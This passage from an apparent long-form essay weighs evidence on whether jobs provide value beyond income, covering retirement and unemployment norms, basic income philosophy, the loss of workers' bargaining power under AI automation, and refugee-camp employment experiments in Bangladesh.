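Alternatively, retirement may have helped by ending people's hopes of finding a job. Hetschko and colleagues suggest that hope also explains why people adapt better to widowhood than to unemployment. Widows know that their husbands will not come back, but unemployed people may still find a job, and "it is hope that keeps them unhappy". If they want a job because others expect them to have one, the norm still explains their unhappiness. But they may just like working, in which case they would be unhappy whatever others thought.

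### Early retirement ages in ten European countries

A later study, *Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2022), avoids some of these problems because the men in it drew no pension. It followed unemployed men aged 50 to 62 in ten European countries between 2004 and 2015. The earliest pension age ranged from 56 in France to 64 for some Danes, and several countries raised it for younger men. Once a man passes that age, some of his contemporaries start to retire, and his having no job looks less odd.

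A man counted as depressed if he had at least four of twelve symptoms, such as poor sleep, guilt or loss of interest. After unemployed men passed the early retirement age, the share with depression fell by 23 percentage points compared with men who could not retire until 63 or 64. (Chan and colleagues report this as a 23% decrease, but a 23% decrease would be only about six points.) The fall was 18 points at first and 37 points after four or five years, when more people their age had retired. Many of the unemployed men also began to describe themselves as retired.

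The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The margin of error runs from about 9 to 37 points, and using a wider comparison group lowers the estimate to 15. Only 27% of the men were depressed on average, so a fall of 37 points probably means that the comparison men were getting worse at the same time. Passing the age led only about one man in ten to retire, a modest change in other people's habits to have relieved so much depression. As the theory predicts, employed men did not improve. But the theory also predicts little change for disabled men, whom nobody expects to work, and the same comparison showed a 36-point rise in depression among them, so the method can evidently produce large figures that have nothing to do with the norm.

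The study is more useful for testing rival explanations. Unemployed men received no more in benefits after passing the age, and they were no more likely to join clubs, volunteer or take courses. Depression fell by 25 points among men with below-median wealth and by 24 points among the rest, whereas poorer men should have gained most if the prospect of a secure pension had lifted their mood. Both estimates are rough enough to hide a real difference, though. The check on benefits also covers only the amounts men received. Officials may have stopped pressing men of that age to find work, which would be a relief even to someone who did not care what his neighbours thought.

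According to Wachtel, in *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?*, the researchers found a similar pattern in American data.

### Where the norm is stronger or weaker

If the norm does harm, unemployment should hurt more where the norm is stronger. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found this across countries. Countries also differ in other ways, including how well they treat the unemployed, so comparisons within one country are more persuasive. Hetschko and colleagues describe a study by Stutzer and Lalive, who judged each region's work ethic by its support for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum. The gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller in regions where fewer people wanted the cuts.

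The economist Andrew Clark used the level of unemployment as a sign of how strong the norm was. He found that in Britain the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs narrows as regional unemployment rises. Chan and colleagues add that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or the other adults in the household, are also jobless. Researchers have found similar regional patterns in Australia, South Africa and Germany. The regional pattern is surprising because high unemployment makes it harder to find a new job, which ought to make jobless people more miserable.

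The gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed men narrows where unemployment is high, at least partly because the men with jobs are worse off. *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany* reports that employed men become less satisfied as regional unemployment rises, while unemployed men suffer much less from it. Employed men may fear for their jobs, or feel stuck in ones they would otherwise leave. And being unemployed among many others does not seem to protect people's physical health. Chan and colleagues note that losing a job raises death rates more where local unemployment is high.

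### Men and women

Unemployment generally does more psychological harm to men than to women. In the German study, men who retired from unemployment but had not been unemployed earlier in life gained about 0.4 points more from retiring than men who retired from jobs, while women in the same position gained almost nothing. The European study found no improvement among women.

The most likely reason is that people expected women of these generations to do less paid work. When the European survey began, between 86% and 93% of men aged 50 to 54 were in the labour force, depending on the country, compared with 51% to 85% of women. Nearly two-thirds of the women the researchers classed as unemployed called themselves homemakers, while hardly any men did. For a woman, "homemaker" is an acceptable answer to the question of what she does. When the researchers excluded homemakers, they found no improvement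 among the other women, but that group was too small for a precise estimate.

The norm affects women too. German women who had been unemployed earlier in their lives gained 0.36 points when they retired from unemployment, and VoxEU reports a gain as high as 0.9 for those who had been looking for work. Chan and colleagues also cite a German study in which living with a partner made unemployment worse for men and easier for women, which makes sense if people still expect a husband to provide. If so, younger women who grew up expecting to have careers should suffer from unemployment more like men do. The European researchers predict this, but their data are too old to test it.

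### Joblessness shared by many or by few

If unemployment hurts people because they are the exception, the harm should depend on how many others are also out of work. Suppose AI replaces one worker in twenty in the agent's town. Her friends still go to work, and she will probably feel much as unemployed people do now. If it replaces twelve in twenty, most of the adults she meets on a weekday morning will also be out of work, and none of them will need to explain why. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the norm of working to weaken if displacement is general, but to keep hurting people if it is uneven.

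Any displacement so far seems to fall mostly on young people in certain occupations, while their friends in nursing or construction are doing fine. The early years of automation could therefore be the hardest for each person who loses a job, even though fewer people will have lost one.

It would be risky to count on the norm fading in time. The older men in these studies could use a respectable description, "retired", that existed before they were born. No country has a similar word for a healthy woman of 35 whose job no longer exists. Van de Kraats and colleagues point out that when governments make job search and training compulsory, they may help some people back into work, but they also reinforce the norm that everyone of working age should have a job, which makes life worse for those who can't find one.

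Unemployment is still a loss when everybody shares it. In Marienthal, few people could look down on a neighbour for having no job, yet its residents still lost heart, though poverty may explain that. Even if the expectation to work disappeared, only the shame of unemployment would go with it. People who miss being useful would still miss it, even if many of their neighbours felt the same.

### Contributive justice

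The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that a society owes its members recognition for what they contribute, as well as a fair share of income. He calls such recognition contributive justice, as distinct from distributive justice, which concerns who gets how much. In a discussion with the economist Daron Acemoglu, Sandel said that people want their work to be a way of "contributing to the common good" and of winning respect for it (Gardels, *The Quest For Contributive Justice*).

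Sandel thinks we have let the labour market decide whose contribution counts. If pay measured contribution, a successful casino owner would contribute as much as thousands of nurses. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher earns millions more by making methamphetamine than he did by teaching, but viewers don't conclude that he has become more useful. During the pandemic, people put up banners to thank delivery drivers and care workers. Sandel regrets that this did not lead to a lasting debate about their pay and standing.

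Acemoglu agreed that markets misjudge some contributions, but doubted that anybody could correct these misjudgments. Esteem develops without anyone planning it, and he feared that intellectuals would decide who deserves it. He pointed out that governments subsidise opera, which has a rich and educated audience, and tax heavy metal, which came out of working-class pubs. Sandel replied that citizens should settle such questions by public debate, and could start with the rules that make some people so rich, such as those that tax wages more heavily than capital gains.

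The complaint is about esteem, but the remedies mostly concern money. They might still work if people take pay as a sign of worth. A higher wage for care workers would then suggest that the country values care. A basic income would not have this effect, because people would receive it whatever they did.

Sandel's argument is harder to apply to people whose work nobody needs any longer than to people whose work others undervalue. Tyssedal (2023) argues in *Good Work* that people can contribute to the good of others through money or work, and that many care especially about doing something themselves. Parents, for example, usually want to look after their children as well as pay for what the children need. But Tyssedal faults people who value contributing without caring about those they are meant to help, and calls this "contribution-fetishism".

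By that standard, if the agent cares about her callers, she should be glad that the AI serves them faster than she did. If the government paid the company to keep her on the phones anyway, she would have a job without contributing anything, and she would probably know it. Tyssedal counts care, housework and volunteering as work, and the agent could contribute through any of them. So contributive justice gives her a good claim to a useful role and to other people's respect for it, but that role doesn't have to be a job.

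### Lost standing and political backlash

Sandel also believes that resentment over recognition has fuelled the populist backlash against elites. Some political scientists make a similar argument about workers displaced by technology. Many of these workers have voted for right-wing populists, who often don't promise more redistribution, although workers who cared only about money should favour parties that do. Jacobs, citing work by Gingrich and Kurer, says that welfare payments have not prevented this shift. The proposed explanation is that benefits replace lost income but not lost standing, so a machine operator may have nearly as much money as before and still feel that people like him used to matter more.

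This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The payments may have made the backlash milder even though they didn't stop it, and nobody knows how the same workers would have voted without them. They may also have been too small to replace the lost wages, so lost income could still be the main grievance. Foreign competition and other changes also occurred alongside the new technology and could have angered the same voters.

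Jacobs's own survey gives the theory mixed support. Workers who cared most about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics and the most eager to dismantle existing institutions. If lost standing were the main cause of political anger, these views should have been strongest among people who work for recognition. But among workers who thought AI would badly damage jobs in their industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is rigged rose most steeply for those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status.

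These are correlations between answers to the same survey, and most respondents had not lost a job to AI. Someone who already distrusts politicians may also expect the worst from new technology. Only people in Britain were asked the most detailed political questions. The survey is a reason to take the theory seriously, but it does not show that lost standing changes how people vote.

Even if the theory is right, giving displaced workers new jobs might not calm them. Jacobs notes that people can lose standing while still employed if AI changes what their job involves. A government could offer the machine operator a job sweeping parks with the same hours and pay. He might be just as angry unless he and his neighbours thought the parks needed sweeping.

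## Autonomy: freedom to refuse work and independence from whoever pays

The machine operator may agree that the parks need sweeping and still hate a job in which a supervisor times his breaks and he can't afford to quit. His complaint is about autonomy, which includes control over the work, the power to refuse a job, and independence from whoever supplies one's income.

A self-employed plumber has more control than a call-centre agent who reads from a script, because he decides which job to do first. A lawyer with forty clients is more independent than a woman who lives on her husband's salary, because the lawyer can lose any one client without much trouble.

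A policy can increase one kind of autonomy and reduce another. Suppose a hotel cleaner earns $24,000 a year and the government introduces a basic income of $14,000. If her manager bullies her, she can now afford to quit. If she stays, he still decides which rooms she cleans and how fast. If she stops working for good, she depends on the government for all her income.

Protecting some workers can also narrow the choices of others. In *The UBI Maze*, Frayne recalls supporting a union campaign to ban temporary contracts at his university while worrying that he would have no job there without them. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, whose work Frayne discusses, favours a basic income partly because it adds to people's options without banning any.

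### The power to walk out

*Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013) collects the main philosophical arguments for and against a basic income. In one, Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. When jobs are scarce, workers put up with petty abuse because the boss can dismiss them. A wife without money of her own can do as she pleases only while her husband approves. Pettit thinks trade unions and maintenance payments help in such cases, but that an unconditional income to fall back on would protect people best.

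The cleaner may benefit from this power without using it, since a manager who knows she could leave has a reason to treat her better. A basic income might therefore give people more control at work too. Van Parijs (1995), in *Real Freedom for All*, adds that it would help people become self-employed, go part-time or accept a lower wage in return for training. Experiments can test whether people given cash do change jobs in this way.

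Karl Widerquist argues that a free person must be able to refuse to serve anyone else, because whoever controls your access to food or shelter can make you do almost anything. Our ancestors could hunt and gather without asking permission, but governments, companies and individuals now own the land. On this view, everyone should unconditionally have enough to live on, though this argument doesn't justify paying more than that.

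Elizabeth Anderson objects that the same payment doesn't buy everyone the same freedom. A man who uses a wheelchair may have to spend more to get around, and a mother can't take a job unless somebody looks after her children. Equal cash payments work best for healthy adults without dependents. She would rather spend the money on education, health care and help for people with particular needs.

### Van Parijs's case for an unconditional income

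Philippe Van Parijs argues from the principle that a just society gives as much real freedom as possible to those who have least of it. Real freedom means having both the legal permission and the means to do whatever one might want to do. He also holds that the government should not favour one way of life, such as a banker's, over another, such as a surfer's. His argument does not depend on employers behaving badly.

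Van Parijs also holds people responsible for their tastes. He imagines two equally talented people called Crazy, who wants a high income and works hard for it, and Lazy, who would rather take it easy. A high tax that pays for a basic income makes Crazy miserable and Lazy very happy. Van Parijs argues that Crazy's misery does not entitle her to more money, because that would reward her only for having expensive tastes. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a review of his book, accepts this point but notes that it concerns people's preferences and not their objective needs.

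The next premise is that people have equal claims to wealth outside themselves, such as land. Suppose Crazy and Lazy each receive a plot. Crazy wants to farm both, and Lazy is happy to rent his to her for $5,000 a year. A government could achieve the same result by charging Crazy $10,000 for the two plots and paying each of them $5,000. Lazy's payment is then a basic income, which he receives for giving up his share of the land.

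Land and inherited wealth would not pay for much. Van Parijs estimated that gifts and bequests came to 10–15% of national income, and a heavy tax on them would discourage saving. He expected the resulting income to be between "the pathetically low" and "the frankly negligible".

He therefore adds jobs to the wealth that everyone should share. Employers often pay more than they need to fill a post, because replacing trained staff is expensive and workers try harder when they have more to lose. As a result, equally capable people remain unemployed although they would gladly do the same job for less. Those who have the job receive what economists call an employment rent, which is the difference between what they get from it and what they would get if wages fell until everyone who wanted a job had one.

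Suppose ten equally skilled people want eight jobs that pay $40,000, and wages would have to fall to $30,000 for the number of jobs to match the number of people who want them. Each job carries a rent of $10,000, or $80,000 in total. Van Parijs would give all ten people an equal claim to the jobs by taxing away this rent and paying each person $8,000. Each worker would have $38,000 after the tax and payment, and the two people without jobs would have $8,000 each.

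No government could work out the rent on every job, so in practice he would tax wages and set the rate to finance the highest basic income the country could sustain. There would be rents to share even without unemployment, because many people in bad jobs want better ones and could do them. He concludes that a rich country owes all its citizens a substantial income, whether or not they work.

Birnbaum (2012), in *Jobs as Gifts*, points out that this conclusion rests heavily on the claim about jobs, and offers a qualified defence of it. Andrew Williams agrees that justice requires a basic income but doubts that it would be so large. He argues that if the aim is for nobody to envy anyone else's resources, counting jobs among those resources does not justify a bigger payment.

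Van Parijs counts a job's other advantages, as well as its pay, among its rents. So if jobs also provide company and respect, people without them are missing more, and by his reasoning society owes them more. Anyone who stresses the non-monetary value of jobs has a reason to support the payment he proposes, though it may be a poor substitute for what the jobless lack.

Automation complicates Van Parijs's argument that high unemployment justifies a higher basic income. If AI left only Leontief's last worker to flip the switch, there would be only one job's rent to share among everybody, and the money would have to come from land, machines and inherited wealth. Van Parijs's case would then depend on whether everyone has an equal claim to those assets, which is easier to defend for land than for a machine that somebody has just built.

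### Why should workers support surfers?

In 1971 Hawaii made newcomers wait a year for welfare, hoping to deter hippies who came for the beaches. "There must be no parasites in paradise," said State Senator Wadsworth Yee. The philosopher John Rawls later reached a similar conclusion about people who surf all day off Malibu. Someone who does no work has eight more hours of leisure than someone who works a standard eight-hour day. Rawls proposed counting that extra leisure as equal in value to the income and other advantages of the worst-off people who work a full day. Under this proposal, the surfers have already received their share and must support themselves.

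The more general objection is that people who take without giving anything back exploit those who work. Stuart White states this as a principle of reciprocity, under which anyone who willingly enjoys the benefits of economic cooperation should contribute to it if they can. They need not contribute as much as they receive, so a disabled man who works ten hours a week may have contributed enough.

White applies this principle separately to each source of money for a basic income. Nobody made the land, so the surfer can claim a share of its value without working. The same goes for machines left by people who have died. But jobs exist only because people cooperate, and White thinks only those willing to contribute should share the rents from them. His objection would leave the surfer with a payment far too small to live on.

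Van Parijs replies that the surfer is not living off anyone else's labour. Jobs are scarce, and by staying on the beach he leaves one for somebody else. He receives at most his share of the rents that people with jobs would otherwise keep, and he will still have to work if he wants an expensive surfboard. Van Parijs says that people with attractive jobs, including himself and most of his readers, are the ones who take too much.

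This reply works best when the surfer could have wanted the job. Gijs van Donselaar imagines four plots of land, enough for Lazy, who wants to farm one, and Crazy, who wants to farm three. If each gets two, Lazy can charge Crazy rent for the plot he doesn't want to farm. Van Donselaar calls this parasitism, because Crazy would be better off if Lazy did not exist, while Lazy would be worse off without Crazy. Van Parijs would answer that Lazy might have wanted to farm more, and that freedom includes options people don't take up. That is a good reason to keep a plot available for Lazy, but it gives less support for paying him when he doesn't farm it.

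Van Donselaar's objection hardly applies to the 23-year-old who wants a call-centre job and can't get one. She is competing for scarce jobs, and the people who get them are better off because she doesn't get one. Paying her is easier to justify than paying a man who never wanted a job, though telling them apart would mean asking both to prove they are looking for work.

Widerquist thinks Van Parijs's appeal to neutrality fails, because the dispute is about who has earned the money, not whose way of life is better. He applies the objection to owners of land and natural resources, who exclude everyone else from them and give nothing in return. On his view, a basic income would be the payment these owners owe to everyone excluded, including surfers.

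Even if the surfer is in the wrong, the government may be unable to do much about it. In a passage quoted on For Work / Against Work's *Van Parijs Citations* page, Van Parijs asks whether cleaning shoes counts as work when the shoes belong to a client, one's child, oneself or one's doll. Zwolinski considers a man who stays at home for years writing a novel that nobody will read. Officials could not decide such cases fairly without prying into people's lives.

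Social pressure might keep the number of surfers down instead. Van Parijs supports both an unconditional income and an ethos of contributing, and *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum, 2011) examines that combination. But this pressure can affect the wrong people, because neighbours who look down on a surfer will probably look down on an unemployed 23-year-old too.

The objection is also weaker if there is nothing useful for the surfer to do. Rawls himself says that if leisure counts as part of people's share, society must ensure that opportunities for fruitful work are generally available. It would be unfair to deny someone support because they don't work if automation had eliminated all the work they could do.

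### Leaving by choice and being pushed out

These philosophers value choice for its own sake, but choice also seems to be good for people, since those who leave work voluntarily fare better than those who are forced to leave. Chan and colleagues report that 20% to 30% of retirees feel they had to retire, because of illness, redundancy or family members who needed care. In several countries, these retirees were worse off physically and mentally than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjusted for health, income, type of job and other life events.

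Ciciolla and colleagues found a similar pattern among mothers, whose well-being depended more on whether their situation matched their wishes than on whether they had a job. Mothers at home who wanted a job fared worst, even compared with mothers who would rather have been at home but worked because they needed the money. On this evidence, neither having a job nor staying at home is better for mothers in general.

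However, these correlations do not show that being able to choose makes people better off. A man who retires with a bad back may feel forced out and unhappy because his back hurts. Adjusting for health removes this problem only if the survey measures his health well. People may also revise their memories. Someone who enjoys retirement may come to believe it was her own idea, while someone who hates it may blame her employer. A mother who is depressed at home may wish she were somewhere else, and if researchers ask about her wishes and her mood at the same time, they can't tell which came first.

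Getting what one wants is also different from having a choice. A mother who wants to stay at home and then loses her job gets what she wanted without having chosen it. The study of mothers therefore shows at most that it is good to get what one wants. To show that choice itself matters, researchers would have to compare people who chose their situation with people who wanted the same situation and got it without choosing.

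An employer can act before that research is done. If the phone company asks for volunteers before it dismisses anybody, most of the people who leave will want to. That is better than picking names from a list, whether people benefit from having a choice or only from getting what they want.

### Living on someone else's money

People who freely choose to give up a job can still become dependent as a result. A woman who leaves work at 30 to bring up children may be glad of it for twenty-five years, until she wants to leave her husband or he leaves her. Chan and colleagues describe a study by Sayer and colleagues in which having their own income helped women leave unhappy marriages but did not make satisfied wives more likely to divorce.

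Lin and Brown found that when couples divorce after age 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%. Many of these women have jobs by then, but years spent raising children have left gaps in their careers and earnings. A survey of their life satisfaction at 40 would not have shown this risk.

Dependence may be hard on men too. Husbands who live entirely on their wives' earnings are more distressed than those who earn about as much as their wives, but this may be because they are embarrassed at not being the breadwinner rather than worried about depending on someone.

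These findings make a good case for having money that a spouse doesn't control, but they do not show that the money has to be a wage. Pettit uses the example of the dependent wife to argue for a basic income, which would also let her leave. Her husband can stop supporting her because he is angry, but a government would have to change the law to stop paying her. Women with jobs may also differ from women without them in ways that make leaving easier.

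A wage does have one advantage over an allowance, in that the cleaner can take her experience to another hotel but can't ask another government for a better basic income. Working also maintains the skills she would need if the payments stopped. However, this protects her only while employers want those skills. The call-centre agent has already lost that protection, and a job that existed only because of a public subsidy would not restore it. In such a job, she would depend on the government as much as if it sent her a cheque, as do citizens of the Gulf states in government jobs funded by oil.

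### Workers whom nobody needs

The economist Evelyn Forget asks, if society doesn't need people to work, "why should we worry about how they spend their time?" *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry, arguing that governments and companies have served ordinary people reasonably well largely because they needed them.

Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. This need gives them reason to build schools to train skilled workers and to extend political rights to motivate soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues say investment in education and the rule of law helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within about two generations. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

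Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, because they need little tax and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Their citizens tend to have less say. Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens of other countries could lose influence in the same way if AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did much of the policing. Strikes would achieve little, and protests might not achieve much more. Paying everyone an income would solve poverty, but it would make people depend more on the government when they had lost their own economic power over it.

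Workers have bargaining power only if someone needs their work and they are able to refuse it. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour but gave them almost no rights, because the slaves could not withhold it. While employers still need people, a basic income strengthens workers by letting them hold out longer in a strike. Once employers no longer need them, refusing to work gives them no bargaining power.

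Few employers need pensioners, yet politicians are usually wary of cutting pensions. This is a weak counterexample, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to draw a pension one day. Norway is a better one. It has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of wealth. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. There is no example yet of a country where hardly anyone does.

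The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in similar scenarios. If progress stopped while hospitals still needed nurses, a nurses' strike would be as powerful as ever. Call-centre agents would be safer too, but only if the nurses were willing to use their power to help others.

### Would shares or a constitutional right be enough?

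People could own part of the machines instead of receiving an allowance. The agent depends on the phone company for her lifelong salary, but if she held shares in many companies, she would not depend on any one of them. Voters might also resent such an income less. Anderson observes that Americans don't seem to mind Alaska paying residents a share of its oil royalties, because they regard this as income from property.

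Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on capital or a basic income, but they expect people to lose influence as AI systems control more resources and make more of the decisions. They point out that governments have seized property before. A shareholder also has less leverage than a worker, because a strike stops production, whereas if she sells her shares, somebody else buys them and production continues. But shares usually carry votes, so millions of small owners could direct the companies if they acted together, though that would be hard to organise.

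A constitutional right to an income would make it harder for a new government to cut the payments. Pettit adds that a payment to everyone is safer than one only to the poor, because every voter would lose from a cut. Paying everyone protects recipients against other voters, but does little against a government that no longer has to listen to voters. A constitutional right protects recipients only if judges will rule against the government and officials and police will obey the judges. It would protect them much less if AI systems controlled by the government did those jobs.

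Wages and savings depend on the law in the same way, and governments have confiscated those too. But workers soon work less when a government confiscates what they have, which deprives it of labor it needs, and people who don't work can't impose that loss. Shares and constitutional rights are therefore useful but incomplete protection. They would be easier to win before most people lose their jobs, while workers can still demand them and people still staff the courts and the police.

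### A reason to be needed that has nothing to do with liking work

The argument about bargaining power applies even to people who dislike their jobs. Suppose a warehouse packer hates his job, has plenty of friends and hobbies, and has neighbours who would think no less of him for staying at home. If someone offered him his full wage for life, he could accept without losing income or identity. He may still want the economy to need people like him, because that would make it harder for whoever pays him to stop.

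He does not have to work himself, though. His own resignation would hardly affect anyone's bargaining power, and other people's jobs protect him whether or not he has one. The argument therefore shows that it could be dangerous for nearly everyone to become unnecessary at once, not that each person needs a job. It also does not support jobs that a government invents to keep people busy, because nobody would mind if the people doing them went on strike.

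Surveys of unemployed people can't measure how serious this danger is. People living on a generous payment might be satisfied with their lives for thirty years and discover how little power they had only when the government decided to cut the payment.

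## Experiments that compare cash with work

A few researchers have tried to test whether people fare worse when they receive a payment than when they earn the same amount in a job. Nobody can run a trial of how a government would treat citizens it no longer needed.

### What a good test would need

Suppose the phone company has 1,000 agents who each earn $36,000 a year. It could randomly choose 500 to keep working and pay the other 500 the same salary to stay at home. The random choice would keep agents who were already depressed from ending up mostly in one group. Because both groups would receive the same pay, any later difference between them must come from the job. In Jacobs's formula, that difference is J − F, the non-monetary value of the job minus the non-monetary value of life without it.

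The trial would have to last for years. In the first few months, the agents at home might enjoy the rest or mope until they found something to do, but neither reaction would show how they would feel at 50. They would also have to believe that the money would keep coming, since people who expect to need a job next year live as if they were between jobs.

To find out which part of a job matters, the company would also need one group that answers phones without pay and another that gets neither work nor money. No employer has run such an experiment. The closest one took place in refugee camps in Bangladesh.

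### Paid work in a refugee camp

The Rohingya are a Muslim minority from Myanmar, and about 780,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape ethnic cleansing. They are not allowed to take formal jobs there. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45, five from each of 149 camp blocks. Only about a tenth had worked in the previous month. The researchers randomly assigned 83 blocks to be offered work and 33 to be offered cash, and used the other 33 for comparison.

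People in the work group were hired as surveyors. Four times each working day, they walked round their block and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as cooking, napping or queuing for rations. The job took about two and a half hours a day, on average three days a week, for eight weeks, and paid 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received the same amount for answering a short weekly survey, which the comparison group answered for 50 taka. The 450 taka at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

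The table shows how the work and cash groups differed from the comparison group after eight weeks. The first row is an index combining the seven measures below it, which are in standard deviations. Higher figures are better in every row, so a positive figure for depression means less depression.

| Measure | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being index | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
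| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Control over life | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The gap of about 0.15 between work and cash on the index is too large to attribute to chance. Hussam and colleagues add that work did four times as much good as cash, but that ratio is uncertain because the true effect of cash could range from slightly negative to about 0.15. The gain from work was large by the standards of the camps. Refugees who had lost family or friends in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not, and eight weeks of part-time work reduced depression by almost as much. A year of weekly counselling for mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations.

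People with work also reported nearly one more healthy day a month and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, while cash made no clear difference to either. The test scores are useful because participants could not have faked a better memory, though they might have exaggerated their happiness to please the researchers, who were also their employers.

Life satisfaction is the exception, since cash raised it almost as much as work did. Work in the camp did more than cash to relieve depression and stress, whereas in rich countries unemployment reduces life satisfaction more reliably than it worsens daily mood. Perhaps few refugees judge their lives by whether they have a job, because hardly anyone around them has one.

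Six weeks after the work ended, the former surveyors still reported greater well-being and less stress than the comparison group. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the effects of working, or not working, for years.

### How many would work for nothing

At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the surveyors one more week of work and told them it would be the last. Each surveyor named the lowest wage they would accept. Those willing to work for nothing could then choose between working the week unpaid and answering a brief survey for a fee that varied at random.

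The paper's introduction and results section give slightly different figures. According to the introduction, 69% of the surveyors would work for nothing, and 77% of those would give up 200 taka to do it, which is 53% of all the surveyors. According to the results section, 97% wanted the extra week and 73% of those would work unpaid, which is about 70% of everyone. Of the people offered 200 taka instead, 78% turned it down, which is 55% of everyone.

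In their abstract, however, Hussam and colleagues report that 66% were willing to forgo cash and work for free. That is higher than the share who would give up 200 taka and slightly lower than the share who would work unpaid. It may include people who turned down smaller fees. The safest summary is that about seven in ten would work for nothing, and a little over half would also give up 200 taka, nearly half a week's pay, to do so.

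These choices had real consequences, and 99% of those who wanted the extra week completed it. Some surveyors may still have hoped that the organisation would offer them paid work later. The researchers checked for such hopes by giving half of all participants a certificate to show other employers. The certificate made no difference to well-being, though it may have been worth little in a camp with so few employers.

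### Why the work helped

The work itself, and not just the knowledge of having a job, seems to have improved well-being. In the weekly surveys, well-being fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since a person had last worked.

Marie Jahoda would have expected the timetable and the company to help, but there is little sign of either. Some surveyors received a calendar showing all their workdays, while others learned their schedule week by week, and both groups felt equally well. Surveyors had about half a conversation more per day than people who received cash, a difference that could be chance, and the extra conversations took place on their days off. Those who had been idle for most of the day beforehand gained no more than the others. (The calendar is a weak test of structure, because even people without one had fixed days and times for their work.)

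Standing within the family is a better candidate. The researchers asked participants to rank themselves on a scale where ten represented the person who brought the most value to their family. People with work ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than people with cash. Men's rankings rose with work and fell with cash, while women's rose by about the same amount with either. Rankings within the wider community showed little further effect once the researchers accounted for standing in the family.

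The well-being index shows a similar pattern. Among men, work raised it by 0.23 and cash by 0.05, while among women, work raised it by 0.17 and cash by 0.09. *The Impact of Employment and Cash Transfers on Psychosocial Wellbeing in Bangladesh*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, cautions that women may have benefited equally from work and cash. The analysis included only 223 women, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

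The Rohingya in the camps are socially conservative, and families expect men to provide for them. Bringing home wages meets that expectation, but bringing home the same sum for answering questions may not. This supports the idea that earning a living has a value no gift can replace. But if that value depends on what families expect of men, it could shrink as expectations change. The researchers also did not assign family standing at random, so they cannot be sure that it caused the improvement.

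### The same task without pay

A second experiment in the camps added a group of people who did the survey task as volunteers. Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Employment on Partnerships* that paid work did significantly more good than volunteering or cash alone. IGC (2024), a research centre that helped fund the study, reports that volunteering brought no psychological benefit.

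This is the strongest experimental evidence so far for the claim that nothing can replace a job. People who were paid to do the activity did better than both those who did it as volunteers and those who were only given cash. But no group had both a secure payment and some voluntary work, which is what the call-centre agent would have if she took the lifelong salary and helped at a food bank. Volunteering may help people much more when they aren't worried about buying vegetables.

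The volunteers also had less reason to think their task would help anyone. In the first experiment, the researchers told the surveyors that better information would help aid organisations serve the refugees. In the second, they said they wanted to understand residents' typical daily activities, but did not present the work as a service to the community. Making tick marks for a research team while other people earn $3 a day for the same task is very different from volunteering in a hospice. The promise of better services might also explain why so many surveyors in the first experiment were willing to work for nothing. Or they may have overestimated how much unpaid work would benefit them.

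Hsu and colleagues recruited 1,080 couples and offered some of them six weeks of work at 1,200 taka a week, drawing lots to decide whether the husband or the wife would do it. Compared with people in couples without the offer, well-being rose by 0.11 standard deviations among employed men and 0.09 among employed women. These gains were about half as large as in the first experiment, although the weekly pay was more than twice as high.

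The wives of employed men gained 0.10, about as much as women who had the job themselves, but the husbands of employed women gained nothing. Couples shared the money whoever earned it, so money alone does not explain the difference. A wife may be relieved that her husband is providing for the family again, while a husband at home may feel that he is not doing his part.

Fifteen months later, the researchers offered the same couples one more week of work and asked each spouse who should take it. Women who had been employed were 18 percentage points more likely to want to take it themselves than the wives of employed men. Men whose wives had been employed were 24 points more likely to want their wife to take it than men who had been employed themselves. Michael Cholbi suspects that people want jobs because they have never been able to imagine anything else, but almost none of these women had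 held a paid job in Myanmar, and their desire for one grew after they tried it. A few years on a secure income might similarly make people want jobs less.

### How far the camp resembles other places

Life without a job offers little in the camps, so F in the formula is very low. Participants spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle, and they could not travel freely, study for a profession or open a proper business. F would be higher for an agent at home on $36,000 a year, who could visit her sister or learn the cello.

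The refugees' job was also pleasant as jobs go. It was light and took seven or eight hours a week, and the employer could dock pay for bad work but never dismissed anyone. Counting neighbours may not have had time to become dull in eight weeks. The agent's job meant full-time hours and angry callers, so its J could well be lower. For both reasons, J − F is probably smaller for her than for the refugees, and it may be negative. A surgeon or a carpenter might lose far more than the refugees did, because their work can be central to their lives in a way that making tick marks is not.

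The scarcity of jobs could matter as well. Only five people in a block of about 200 adults took part, so anyone with work had something that most of their neighbours wanted. If everyone in the block had a job, having one might do less to raise a man's standing at home.

Despite these limits, the first experiment is evidence against the view, held by some economists, that work is only a burden. Very poor people, for whom $5.30 was a large sum, did better working for it than receiving it for almost nothing.

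### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

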